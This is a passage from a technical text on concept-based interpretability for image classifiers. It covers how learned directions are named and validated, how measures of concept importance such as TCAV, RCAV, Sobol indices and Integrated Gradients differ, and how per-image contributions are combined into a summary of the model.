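Because the dictionary doesn't depend on any network, two classifiers with different architectures can share it, and one can compare their strategies directly. Directions from hidden layers don't allow this, since each network has its own activation space. But a dictionary of pixel patterns can't reveal which concepts a network has formed. A wheel seen from the side has very different pixels from a wheel seen from the front, although a good classifier may represent both along one direction. This limitation matters much less for a watermark, which looks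 nearly the same in every image.

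## Naming the directions and checking the names

The method that finds a learned direction produces a list of numbers, not a name, so a person or a program has to examine what the direction responds to and name it. Readers of the finished summary mostly see these names, and a wrong one can make a sound classifier look faulty.

### Asking people and matching text

The simplest approach is to show people the crops with the highest concept factors and ask what the crops have in common. This needs no annotated data, and the answer can be any word or phrase. But it is slow for several hundred directions. In the test of ACE's groups, people were also much better at seeing which pictures belonged together than at agreeing on a word for them.

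A common test can also overestimate how well people have understood a direction. Participants see images that activate a neuron strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it more. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing. Participants still chose correctly 60% of the time for a ResNet50, compared with 50% for guessing, presumably because they could rule out the wrong image.

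Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, automated the choice with CLIP, a model that turns both pictures and text into vectors and places a picture close to its caption. They trained an SAE on CLIP's image embeddings and collected the 20,000 most frequent English words. Each concept then received the word t that maximises

cos(q, T(t)),

where q is the concept's encoding direction, T(t) is CLIP's vector for the word, and cos is the dot product of the two vectors after scaling both to length 1. One direction received the name *asleep*, and its top images showed sleeping animals of several species.

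This search always returns a word, even for a direction that means nothing. Rao and colleagues therefore sampled concepts with high, medium and low similarity to their names. They asked people whether each concept's top images shared a recognisable meaning and, if so, whether the name was accurate. Both ratings fell with similarity, which can therefore serve as a rough confidence score. Directions can be compared directly with words only because CLIP represents images and words in the same space. For an ordinary classifier, one has to run the direction's top images through CLIP, and the name then depends partly on how CLIP represents them.

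### Overlap with annotated regions

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that compares each detector with image regions that people have already labelled. The team assembled a dataset for this purpose, Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts. Most of its labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images.

The original version names single neurons. It finds the activation level that a neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, enlarges the neuron's activation map to the size of the image, and marks every pixel above that level. It then measures the overlap with each concept as intersection over union:

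IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|.

M is the set of pixels that the detector marks, L is the set that annotators labelled with the concept, and the vertical bars count pixels. The method sums the counts over the whole dataset before dividing. It names the neuron after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that IoU exceeds 0.04. The same procedure works for any direction once the patch embeddings are projected onto it.

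Suppose annotators labelled 40 pixels as *wheel* and a detector marks 30. If 20 pixels are in both sets, the union has 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 pixels and the IoU is 20/50 = 0.4. If only 3 pixels are in both, the IoU is 3/67 = 0.045, which still passes. Here, 27 of the 30 marked pixels show something other than a wheel, and the detector misses 37 of the 40 wheel pixels.

The threshold has to be low because each neuron marks so few pixels. If wheels cover 5% of all pixels, a neuron that marks 0.5% of all pixels, all of them on wheels, has an IoU of only 0.1. Random marking at that rate would give at most 0.005, so an IoU of 0.04 indicates a real association but doesn't show that the name is a good description.

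The IoU also hides the kind of error. It depends on precision P and recall R through

1/IoU = 1/P + 1/R − 1.

A detector that marks only wheel pixels, but just 4% of them, has an IoU of 0.04. So does one that marks every wheel pixel but is wrong about 96% of the pixels it marks. The name *wheel* is accurate for the first detector but badly misleading for the second.

Bau and colleagues checked their method's names for neurons with online raters, who saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of names written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the names written by people but only 37% of the automatic ones, because Broden has few words for simple patterns. For one neuron in the fourth layer,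 a person wrote "horizontal lines" and the method chose *crosswalk*.

They also rotated the layer's activation space at random, which preserves all the information but replaces the neurons with arbitrary directions. The number of distinct concepts fell by 80%, so the names evidently depend on something real in the network, although arbitrary directions still produced some concepts.

### Names for 512 direction pairs

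Doumanoglou and colleagues used Network Dissection to label 512 direction pairs from a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They kept each detector's learned threshold in place of the 0.5% rule. Of the 512 detectors, 407 passed the 0.04 threshold, and together they covered 269 distinct concepts:

| Kind of concept | Detectors | Distinct names |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 236 | 165 |
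| Object | 128 | 66 |
| Texture | 27 | 22 |
| Part | 11 | 11 |
| Material | 4 | 4 |
| Colour | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 407 | 269 |

The network's own 512 channels produced 414 named detectors, slightly more than the direction pairs did, but only 204 distinct names. The direction pairs therefore cover a wider range of concepts.

More than half of the named detectors have scene names, which can be misleading. A scene label covers the whole image, so every pixel of a bedroom photograph counts as *bedroom*. A detector for an unlabelled object that appears only in bedrooms could therefore also be named *bedroom*. A reader would then learn where the object occurs, but little about what the detector responds to.

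Several detectors can share a name because Network Dissection labels each one separately. One detector might respond to mown grass and another to tall grass, but Broden has only the word *grass* for both. The detectors average 0.81 precision and 0.20 recall, which is consistent with this explanation. If 1,000 patches contain grass, a detector with these values marks about 247 patches, of which 200 contain grass, and misses the other 800. Grass may therefore be present in a patch, or even a whole image, where the detector doesn't fire.

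Splitting explains only part of the low recall. Using the annotations to choose a looser threshold for each unmerged detector raised recall to 0.43, more than merging same-named detectors did, but lowered precision to 0.60. Many detectors evidently respond to some examples of their concept too weakly to pass their original strict thresholds.

Merging by name also misses detectors that have different names but jointly cover one concept. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* builds groups more carefully. It starts with the SAE feature that best matches the annotated concept, sets aside the images that feature covers, and finds the feature that best matches the rest. It repeats this until another feature no longer improves the group's F1 score. For *striped belly*, the group might combine a feature for stripes with one for bellies, neither of which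 would match well alone.

### How the annotated dataset affects the names

A name can only come from the labels available. To test how much this matters, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, labelled the neurons of one scene classifier twice, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, two of the datasets that make up Broden. Of the 123 neurons that passed the threshold with both, about half received very different names (60 in the main text, 69 in the appendix). Neuron 239, for example, was named a *pool table* detector using ADE20k and a *horse* detector using Pascal.

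Only 7 of the 69 neurons passed the threshold for both names, so most of them probably do not respond to two unrelated things. Another neuron was named *washer* with one dataset and *bicycle* with the other. Perhaps it responds to large round shapes, for which neither dataset has a label.

Explanations of whole classes also changed with the dataset. The main concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. The two datasets contain quite different pictures. A Pascal bedroom picture tends to be a close view of a person or animal on a bed, while ADE20k shows the whole room.

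Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained concept activation vectors for 32 concepts on each dataset. The vectors detected their concepts well, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1. A vector trained on one dataset may therefore fail on the other. The network may still represent a chair the same way in both datasets, because concept activation vectors are decoding directions, which change with whatever else varies in the data even when the encoding direction stays the same.

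They recommend choosing an annotated dataset that resembles the classifier's training images. They measured the resemblance by resetting the classifier's last layer and retraining it on each dataset to reproduce the original predictions. The retrained classifier reached 75.7% accuracy on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. An explanation that uses only the labelled concepts is unlikely to do better.

Their second finding is that concepts can be harder to learn than the classes they explain. If a network recognises bathrooms by their toilets, one would expect it to recognise toilets at least as well as bathrooms. They trained linear classifiers for the Broden concepts and compared their average precision with that of the scene classes, adjusting for how common each concept or class is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the classes. For a dataset of bird species, it was 2.3% for the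 concepts and 65.9% for the species. One method explained *bathroom*, which scored 43.3%, by five concepts, all of which scored lower: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

These figures are a good reason to distrust an explanation that depends on *screen door*, but they don't show that the other names are wrong. Several unreliable cues can together support a reliable decision, so a class can be easier to recognise than any one of its parts. The comparison also favours the classes, because the network had trained on many images of each scene, while many concepts had few labelled examples.

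### Testing sparse autoencoder features in 2026

Three studies from 2026 asked whether the features of vision SAEs correspond to anything people recognise.

Colin and colleagues ran the largest test, with about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. They trained SAEs on six vision transformers and picked the features that contributed most to classifying 559 ImageNet photographs. Participants saw an artificial image that strongly activates the feature, along with nine real images and heatmaps of where it activates. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to activate in a new image or described the feature in words. The researchers scored each click against the feature's heatmap, and each description by its CLIP similarity to crops that activate the feature.

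| Network | Pointing (chance = 50) | Description (chance = 0.19) | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 3.68 |

Scores were well above chance for all six networks, so people learned something about the features. The four general-purpose networks scored below ViT-B on both tasks. ViT-B is the same size but was trained on class labels. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which came last in pointing and second to last in description, so a namer's confidence is poor evidence that the name is right.

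Networks whose features fire in small regions had higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.91 with pointing). That makes sense, since a small region gives people less to guess about, but a correlation across six networks is weak evidence.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested whether a feature's description can predict its behaviour. They divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid and had a model caption every cell. A language model read the captions and activations for five images and wrote a description of the feature. It then used the description to predict the activations in ten new images, five of which activated the feature strongly. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

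Across 27 combinations of SAE, network and dataset, the mean score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, even though most of the SAEs' reconstructions explained over 90% of the variation in the embeddings. Good reconstruction is evidently a poor guide to whether anyone can describe the features. Common measures of SAE quality mostly did not agree with the score or with each other.

The low scores may partly reflect the setup. Two of the three SAE types were barely sparse, with about 50% and 20% of their features active at once, and they averaged 0.26 and 0.08 respectively. The third used matching pursuit, had under 1% of its features active, and averaged 0.35. The captions also lose visual detail, so a feature with a clear meaning can still score badly. The automatic scores correlated with human scores at 0.62, but that check covered only 16 participants and two features (branches and water), and the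 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* addresses a weakness in both studies. A feature can correlate with a concept without representing it, so a "striped belly" feature may respond to the habitat of striped birds instead. The paper therefore uses pairs of artificial images that differ in one property, such as a bird with a solid belly and the same bird with a striped one. Changing the belly from solid to striped should switch on the features matched to *striped* and switch off those matched to *solid*.

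Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but tended to respond less reliably to these changes. Part of the better match is luck, because more features mean more chances to fit a label. This raises even an untrained SAE's score, so the paper subtracts that score. Of the measures the paper compared, only its own two reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

### Rejecting or qualifying a name

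These results suggest a procedure for deciding what to do with a proposed name:

1. Score the name on images that played no part in choosing it, as Doumanoglou and colleagues did by splitting Broden in two. Report precision and recall along with the IoU. Low precision is a reason to reject the name. High precision with low recall calls for a narrower claim, such as "some kinds of grass".
2. Label the direction again with a second annotated dataset. If the names are close, as with *runway* and *airplane*, a broader description may cover both. If they are as far apart as *pool table* and *horse*, drop both names until someone has looked at the crops.
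3. Check whether the crops belong together, without using any labels. Doumanoglou and colleagues took 100 images per detector, cropped the region where it fired, and measured the average distance between the crops' CLIP embeddings. The average was 6.73 for the 512 direction pairs, 7.02 for the raw channels and 7.50 for PCA. There is no natural cut-off, so the measure is most useful for finding the worst directions in a set. If a direction's crops form separate groups, it mixes concepts, and one can either list all of them or split the direction by clustering, as Graziani and colleagues did.
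4. If the crops clearly belong together but no word fits, leave the direction unnamed and show its crops beside an identifying number. Colin and colleagues point out that people may be able to predict where a feature fires without being able to describe it. Labels can also make a coherent direction look mixed. On VGG16, direction pairs had no advantage over NMF in precision, but their crops were more alike (6.93 against 7.44), possibly because Broden lacks words for what they detect.
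5. Before drawing a conclusion that depends on the name, change the named property in some images and leave the rest alone. If a supposed watermark detector still fires after someone has removed the watermark, the name is wrong or incomplete.

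## Measuring how each concept affects each class

A direction can have an accurate name and still make no difference to the prediction, as seemed to be the case for asphalt and police vans. A summary therefore needs a number for each concept's effect on each class. Some of the measures researchers have proposed count how often a concept raises the class score, while others measure how much it changes the score. Two summaries of one network can rank the same concepts differently just because they use different measures.

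### Counting how often the score rises

The TCAV score starts from a slope. Let z(x) be the class's logit as a function of the activations x at the chosen layer, and let e be a vector of length 1 along the concept direction. The directional derivative

S(x) = ∇z(x) · e

is the rate at which the logit changes when x begins to move along e. The score is the share of the class's images for which this rate is positive:

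TCAV = (number of class images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class images).

A score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras means that a tiny step towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit in 90% of the zebra images.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector and therefore a score. To guard against meaningless concepts, Kim and colleagues train the vector many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random pictures. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5. They found that related concepts such as *striped*, *dotted* and *meshed* tend to have overlapping vectors. In many of their experiments they trained *striped* against the other two textures, so the score measures the effect of stripes relative to those patterns rather than to pictures in general.

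At the last layer, the slope is the same for every image, so a single vector can only score 0 or 1. An average of 0.9 over 500 vectors therefore means that 90% of the vectors pointed in a direction that raises the class score, not that the score rises for 90% of the images.

RCAV, which Pfau and colleagues introduced in *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021), replaces the slope with an actual step. It moves the activations a fixed distance a along the concept direction, runs the rest of the network, and checks whether the class probability p went up or down:

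RCAV = average over images of sign(p(x + a·e) − p(x)).

On this scale, +1 means that the probability rose in every image, −1 that it fell in every image, and 0 that rises and falls balanced out. A significance test compares the score with the scores of random directions. On the paper's own benchmarks, RCAV was more accurate, more robust and faster than TCAV. But on one dataset it detected, in only two layers, sensitivity to concepts that affect the whole image, so a score near zero can also mean that the analyst picked the wrong layer.

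Replacing the logit with the probability can reverse the measured effect of a concept. Suppose an image has a logit of 2 for *police van* and 1 for *ambulance*, and these are the only classes. The probability of *police van* is 0.73. If a flashing light raises the logits to 3 and 4, that probability drops to 0.27. TCAV counts the light as evidence for a police van because the logit rose, while RCAV counts it as evidence against one because the probability fell.

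### Why sign is not size

Both scores discard the size of the change. Take a network with two classes in which the second class has only zero weights, so that its logit never moves. In the first class, concept A has a weight of 2 and concept B a weight of 0.01:

logit = 2a + 0.01b,

where a and b are the two concept factors. One more unit of A raises the logit by 2, and one more unit of B raises it by 0.01. The effects differ 200-fold. Starting from a logit of 0, A takes the probability from 50% to 88%, while B takes it from 50% to 50.25%. Yet both changes are positive in every image, so A and B both get the top TCAV score and the top RCAV score. The test against random directions can't separate them either. It uses the same scores, so A and B must pass or fail together.

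Sign-based scores can also understate a concept's effect. A concept that raises the logit by 5 in half the images and lowers it by 5 in the other half gets an RCAV score of about 0, although it strongly affects every prediction. These scores measure how consistent the direction of the effect is, which is worth knowing, but readers of a bar chart labelled "importance" will probably assume the bars show the effect's size.

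Kim and colleagues noted that TCAV depends only on the sign and that a measure could include the magnitude too. Ignoring magnitude also affects published summaries. Doumanoglou and colleagues diagrammed the concepts with RCAV scores beyond ±0.99 for various scene and action classes, and some of the concepts seemed irrelevant to their class. They offer three explanations, and the score alone isn't enough to choose between them. The network may really be sensitive to the concept, which is plausible because the two classifiers were right only 56.5% and 28.4% of the time. Alternatively, the effect may be consistent but tiny, or the concept may have the wrong name.

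### Measures that keep the size

For the last layer, the simplest alternative is v · s, the change in the logit per unit of the concept. Doumanoglou and colleagues call it the concept-class relation coefficient, and it requires no images. In the example, it is 2 for A and 0.01 for B.

A coefficient measures how much the logit changes per unit of a concept's factor, but not how much of the concept the images contain. For example, a concept with a coefficient of 0.5 whose factor ranges from 0 to 10 can move the logit by 5, while one with a coefficient of 2 whose factor never exceeds 1 can move it by only 2.

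Gradient-based attribution takes the amount into account. Fel and colleagues, in the paper that sorted the espresso images, treat concept importance as a version of an older problem, that of scoring the pixels of an image. They take one image's factorized activations, uV, and ask how the logit z(uV) depends on each concept factor uᵢ. Several familiar methods then become measures of concept importance:

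- The plain gradient, ∂z/∂uᵢ, is the slope that TCAV uses.
- Gradient × input multiplies this slope by the factor: uᵢ · ∂z/∂uᵢ.
- Occlusion sets the factor to zero and records how far the logit falls.
- SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of u, because gradients in large networks are erratic.
- Integrated Gradients averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline u′ to u, and multiplies it by the distance covered:

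IGᵢ = (uᵢ − u′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂z/∂uᵢ (u′ + t(u − u′)) dt.

Averaging the gradient along a path matters when a concept's effect levels off. Suppose the logit rises linearly by 3 over the first unit of wheel and then stays flat. In an image with two units of wheel, the local slope is 0, so the plain gradient and gradient × input both give wheels no importance. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the path from a baseline of zero. The slope is 3 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1.5. Multiplying by the two units of wheel gives 3, which is exactly what the wheels contributed.

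At the last layer, the logit is linear in the concept amounts uᵢ, so most of the differences between methods disappear. The logit is a constant plus the sum of uᵢ(v · sᵢ), and gradient × input, occlusion, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline all return uᵢ(v · sᵢ). Fel and colleagues proved that these three methods, along with one based on random masking, give the best possible result at this layer on three common tests of faithfulness. These tests set concepts to zero and measure the change in the logit, so the theorem partly restates how they define importance. It is still a good reason to avoid the plain gradient, v · sᵢ, which ignores how much of the concept is in the image.

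CRAFT takes another route, with a tool from engineering called the total Sobol index. It multiplies each concept factor by a random number mᵢ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and records the output Y. After many repetitions, the importance of concept i is

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all masks except mᵢ)] / Var(Y).

The numerator is the output's variance when only mᵢ varies and every other mask is fixed, averaged over the values of the other masks. So the index is the share of the output's variance that involves concept i, alone or in combination with other concepts.

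Fel and colleagues chose the total Sobol index because it needs no gradients, which get noisier the further a layer is from the output. It also captures interactions between concepts. If the output is m₁ × m₂, so that each concept matters only when the other is present, both concepts have an index of 4/7. The indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the variation that the two concepts produce together.

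The index has drawbacks of its own. It has no sign, so a concept that lowers the logit by 2 gets the same value as one that raises it by 2. In the linear case it is also proportional to the square of the contribution, which exaggerates differences:

| Measure | Concept A | Concept B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RCAV score | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| Coefficient v · s | 2 | 0.01 | 200 |
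| Gradient × input, occlusion, Integrated Gradients | 2 | 0.01 | 200 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.999975 | 0.000025 | 40,000 |

The table assumes that the image contains one unit of each concept, that the baseline is zero, and that Sobol indices are computed for the logit. The masks vary independently, although real concepts often appear together.

Fel and colleagues compared the Sobol and TCAV rankings on more than 100,000 images by removing concepts in order of importance. The logit fell faster under the Sobol ranking. Some of this advantage may come from ties, since TCAV can't rank concepts that all have the top score.

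### Which direction to step along

Except for the Sobol index, these measures depend on a slope or a step along some direction, and the wrong direction can give the wrong sign. Take the earlier two-dimensional example, with the asphalt direction s = (1, 0), the distractor d = (1, 1) and the filter w = (1, −1), and suppose the class vector is v = (1, 2). Then

v · s = 1, but v · w = −1.

Adding asphalt raises the logit, but a test that steps along the filter w shows the logit falling, because the step also removes some of the distractor. The step adds two units of asphalt, which raise the logit by 2, and removes one unit of distractor, which lowers it by v · d = 3, so the logit falls by 1. At the last layer, TCAV would therefore give asphalt a score of 0, the strongest possible negative result, when the correct score is 1.

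Pahde and colleagues show that the filter can point in the wrong direction even without a slanted distractor. They generated points in two dimensions, with the concept on the horizontal axis and random noise on both, and then multiplied all horizontal values by 1,000. The concept was still on the horizontal axis, but the filter's horizontal weight shrank in inverse proportion, because larger values need less weight to produce the same output. The filter therefore pointed almost entirely along the vertical axis, which was unrelated to the concept. Rescaling the features beforehand helps, but they note that people who train concept vectors usually skip this step.

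The pattern-based vector is an alternative to the filter. When images are labelled as either having the concept or not, it is the average embedding with the concept minus the average embedding without it, so it has no settings to tune. In a two-dimensional test of TCAV with a distractor at 45 degrees, this vector lined up with the concept and the filter didn't. The vector also captures anything else that tends to accompany the concept, so its quality depends on which images are chosen.

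Because the original versions of TCAV and RCAV both step along a filter, a surprising score from either is worth recomputing with an encoding direction before it is used as evidence. Their results aren't necessarily wrong, and stripes very likely do matter for zebras. Doumanoglou and colleagues use RCAV with their learned encoding directions instead of filters.

### Interpretability against influence

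With RCAV in this form, Doumanoglou and colleagues asked whether the directions that people can name are also the ones that move predictions. Their measure of influence is the size of the RCAV score, ignoring its sign, averaged over every combination of direction and class:

| Network | Directions | PCA | NMF | Pairs, unconstrained | Pairs, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 448 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
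| VGG16 | 448 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Inception-v3 | 1,792 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| ResNet50 | 1,792 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| EfficientNet | 1,120 | 0.95 | – | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The last two columns are the two versions of uncertainty region alignment. On ResNet18 there is a clear trade-off between detector precision and influence. PCA has the least precise detectors but the most influence, at 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the constrained direction pairs. On VGG16 the direction pairs beat PCA on both precision and influence. On the other three networks the gaps are small.

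Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that a direction nobody can name often mixes several concepts and so affects many classes, while a clean concept affects only a few. That is plausible, but the measure also gives such mixtures an advantage because it averages over all classes and ignores the size of each effect. A direction that has a very small but consistent effect on all 365 scene classes scores higher than one that determines whether the network chooses *runway* or *highway* but has no consistent effect on the rest. The ResNet18 result therefore doesn't show that PCA's directions matter more to the network's decisions.

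A second measure counts the directions whose effect on at least one class is significant compared with random directions. The number of significant combinations of class and direction is in brackets:

| Network | Directions | No alignment | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 1,120 | 93 (216) | 107 (243) | 673 (1,484) |
| ResNet50 | 1,792 | 370 (548) | 393 (570) | 1,353 (3,913) |
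| ResNet18 | 448 | 291 (2,104) | 264 (1,565) | 304 (1,692) |

On EfficientNet, constrained alignment raised the number of influential directions from 93 to 673, while detector precision stayed at 0.74. The gain on ResNet50 was also large. On ResNet18, the number rose only from 291 to 304, and the number of significant combinations fell by a fifth.

On EfficientNet, the average influence in the first table is close to meaningless. The unconstrained and constrained versions both average 0.94, although the second table shows 107 significant directions for one and 673 for the other. In the version with 107, fewer than a tenth of the directions pass the significance test, so random directions must often score about as high as the learned ones.

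The counts are better evidence, with two reservations. Constrained training moves embeddings along the encoding directions and rewards the resulting change in the prediction. RCAV moves embeddings along the same directions, so it unsurprisingly finds more effects after this training. The constrained version also adds the filter-signal orthogonality loss, which may account for some of the gain. The bracketed figures fit the idea that clean concepts have narrow effects. An influential direction significantly affects an average of 2.2 of 1,000 classes on EfficientNet and 5.6 classes on ResNet18. But the counts don't include PCA or NMF, so they can't show whether less interpretable directions affect more classes.

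Doumanoglou and colleagues also compared their learned directions on ResNet18 with pattern-based vectors trained on labels for the same concepts. The labelled vector was significantly more influential in 34% of the combinations of concept and class, and they conclude that the learned directions have more influence. That conclusion seems too strong, because their test counts a labelled vector as more influential only if its score is strictly higher than that of every learned direction with the same name. Scores can't exceed 1, so ties may be common, and each tie counts against the labelled vector.

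### From a coefficient to a contribution

A coefficient such as v · s is a fact about the network, the same for every image. To explain one prediction, Doumanoglou and colleagues multiply it by a local factor. The contribution of concept i at patch p is

(v · sᵢ) × (aₚᵢ − a⁰ₚᵢ),

where aₚᵢ is the concept factor, measured from the detector's threshold. It is positive if the concept is present and negative if it is absent. The second term, a⁰ₚᵢ, is the same quantity for an artificial baseline image, the ambiguous one from uncertainty region alignment. Averaging over patches gives the concept's contribution to the image's logit, and drawing the values patch by patch gives a map.

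A contribution can be positive in two ways. If the coefficient is 2 and the patch has 1.5 units more of the concept than the baseline, the contribution is +3. If the coefficient is −2 and the patch has 1.5 units less, the contribution is also +3. In the second case, the logit is higher because the patch has less of a concept that counts against the class, so the map can be brightest where the concept is missing.

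They applied this to a photograph that the ResNet18 scene classifier correctly labelled *baseball field*, with a logit of 19.7. The baseline's logit was 0.0003, so the contributions had to account for almost all of the 19.7. The largest positive contributions came from two concepts named after scenes, *batter's box* and *baseball stadium*, and from the absence of *train* and *forest road*. A heatmap over the pixels could hardly have shown these absences, because there is no train in the picture to highlight.

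The individual contributions may not be reliable. Because real filters are imperfect, the contributions don't add up exactly, so the method adds a correction to each concept. For eight of the concepts that the paper discusses, the correction changed the sign of the contribution. One of these was *train*, so the credit given to its absence depends on the correction. *Forest road*, *batter's box* and *baseball stadium* kept their signs. Only 0.28 of the logit, about 1.4%, remained unexplained, but this doesn't show that the individual contributions are right, because the correction makes the total come out right by construction.

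The credit for absent concepts also depends on the baseline. NMF-based methods usually measure from zero, where no concept is present. An absent concept then has a factor of zero and contributes nothing. Its Sobol index is also zero, since a random mask can't change a zero. With an ambiguous baseline, the absence of a forest road counts as evidence, because the reference point is an image that might contain one. Either baseline is reasonable, but the resulting scores mean different things, so a summary should state which one it uses.

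### Why this class and not that one

The forest road matters mainly because the picture might have shown a different scene. Similarly, people often want to know why a classifier predicted class P rather than class Q, especially when it makes a mistake. A list of the concepts important for P may not help, because the same concepts may be important for Q.

In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) reverse the usual order by scoring the activations before extracting any concepts. For each class, they take 500 images that the network assigned to it and measure how much each position in the last convolutional layer contributed to the class. They discard positions with negative contributions and weight the others by their contribution. NMF then finds four concepts, each illustrated by the image crops that match it best.

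To check an explanation, researchers stitched one crop for each of the four concepts into a single picture. A ResNet50 classified this picture correctly for 99.6% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The test is too easy if the crops already show the class on their own, so the researchers repeated it with crops that the network assigned to other classes. The network still classified the combined picture correctly for 91.1% of the classes. In one case, it had labelled the four crops *jack-o'-lantern*, *volleyball*, *volleyball* and *horizontal bar*, and classified the combined picture as *basketball* with 96% confidence.

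The test failed for *Alaskan malamute* even with the easier crops. The network gave the stitched picture a probability of 0.26 for *malamute* and 0.42 for *Siberian husky*. The concepts for the two breeds looked virtually the same, so the explanation left out the features that distinguish them.

They therefore trained a linear classifier to distinguish the positions that support *malamute* from those that support *husky*, and used its output in place of the contribution scores. With the new concepts, the probability of *malamute* rose to 0.81. The linear classifier is a filter, so it is well suited to selecting and weighting positions, which is all it is used for here, while NMF still supplies the directions. The stitching test shows that the crops together are enough to produce the class, but it doesn't show which of them the network needs.

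Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, give each concept a number for a pair of classes. They apply Integrated Gradients to the margin, the logit of P minus the logit of Q. At the last layer, with a baseline of zero, the result is simply

uᵢ × (v_P − v_Q) · sᵢ,

the concept factor times the difference between the two coefficients. A positive value favours P and a negative value favours Q.

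Their main example is *beagle* against *English foxhound*, a pair that the ResNet50 they studied often confuses. They extracted ten concepts from beagle images. Concept 9 was important for *beagle* in general but did little to distinguish the two breeds. Concept 2 had a strongly negative value, which means it pushed the decision towards *foxhound*, although an ordinary summary would list it as a beagle concept.

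A concept can be highly important for *beagle* but barely change the margin between *beagle* and *foxhound*, because its effect on the margin is the difference between its effects on the two logits. Suppose a concept adds 3 to the beagle logit and 2.9 to the foxhound logit. Its effect on the margin is only 3 − 2.9 = 0.1. If it added 3.5 to the foxhound logit, the effect would be −0.5. Visser and colleagues found several concepts with large effects on both breeds that partly cancelled, presumably because they represent features common to hounds. The same ten concepts better separated *beagle* from *Rhodesian ridgeback*, which the network confuses with *beagle* less often. Several raised the beagle logit and left the ridgeback logit almost unchanged or slightly lower. This may be why the network confuses this pair less often, although the comparison covers only two pairs.

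They also tested the ranking on 202 pairs of classes by removing the top two concepts and measuring the margin. The margin moved further in the predicted direction than when they removed two random concepts. The advantage over ordinary importance was clearest for concepts that favour Q, which makes sense because an ordinary ranking for P can't identify them. To remove a concept, they subtracted the part of the activation that lay along its direction. NMF directions aren't at right angles, so this also removes part of any similar concept.

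Visser and colleagues advise relying more on the order and sign of their values than on the exact sizes, because NMF reconstructs the activations imperfectly. Their values still give an approximate size, which sign-based scores omit. For a pair like *beagle* and *foxhound*, where the effects nearly cancel, even a small reconstruction error could change the sign.

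## Combining scores across images into a summary of the model

A contribution of +3 for wheels accounts for part of one image's score. A summary of the model has to combine thousands of such contributions, and different ways of combining them can rank the same concepts differently.

### From an image table to a class table

Start with a table for one class k, with a row for each image and a column for each concept. The entry cₙᵢ is the contribution of concept i to the class's logit in image n. Averaging each column over the Nₖ images of the class gives one row, and stacking the rows of all the classes gives a class-by-concept table:

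Mₖᵢ = (1/Nₖ) Σₙ cₙᵢ.

Taking the mean across images is useful because, if the contributions add up to each image's logit, their means add up to the average logit. But the mean contributions may not resemble those of any real image.

Averaging concept scores across images can hide how the network combines concepts in each image. For example, in 100 images of one class, concept A might add 3.0 to the logit in 60 images, concept B 2.5 in the other 40, and concept C 1.2 in all 100. No image contains both A and B, and where B appears, it contributes about twice as much as C. The means are 1.8 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.2 for C, so a reader who saw only the means would probably conclude that the network usually combines all three concepts and relies on B the least.

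The example also includes a concept D, which contributes +2 in half the images and −2 in the rest. Its mean contribution is zero, although it strongly affects every score. A concept's contribution can change sign between images at an earlier layer, or with a baseline that counts the concept's absence as evidence. It can't at the last layer with non-negative concept factors and a baseline of zero, because each coefficient is fixed there. The table assumes an earlier layer, with D present in every image.

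| Concept | Mean | Mean absolute value | Images where present | Mean where present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 1.8 | 60% | 3.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 40% | 2.5 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.2 | 100% | 1.2 |
| D | 0 | 2.0 | 100% | 0 |

Each column gives a different ranking. The mean absolute value puts D first but doesn't show the direction of the effect, so a concept that always lowers the logit by 2 would look the same. Frequency doesn't show the size of the effect. It also depends on the detector's threshold, and a detector with low recall will make a common concept look rare. The mean where present doesn't show how rare a concept is, which is sometimes an advantage, because a watermark that adds 4 to the logit in 2% of the images has an overall mean of 0.08 and would be easy to overlook in a long list.

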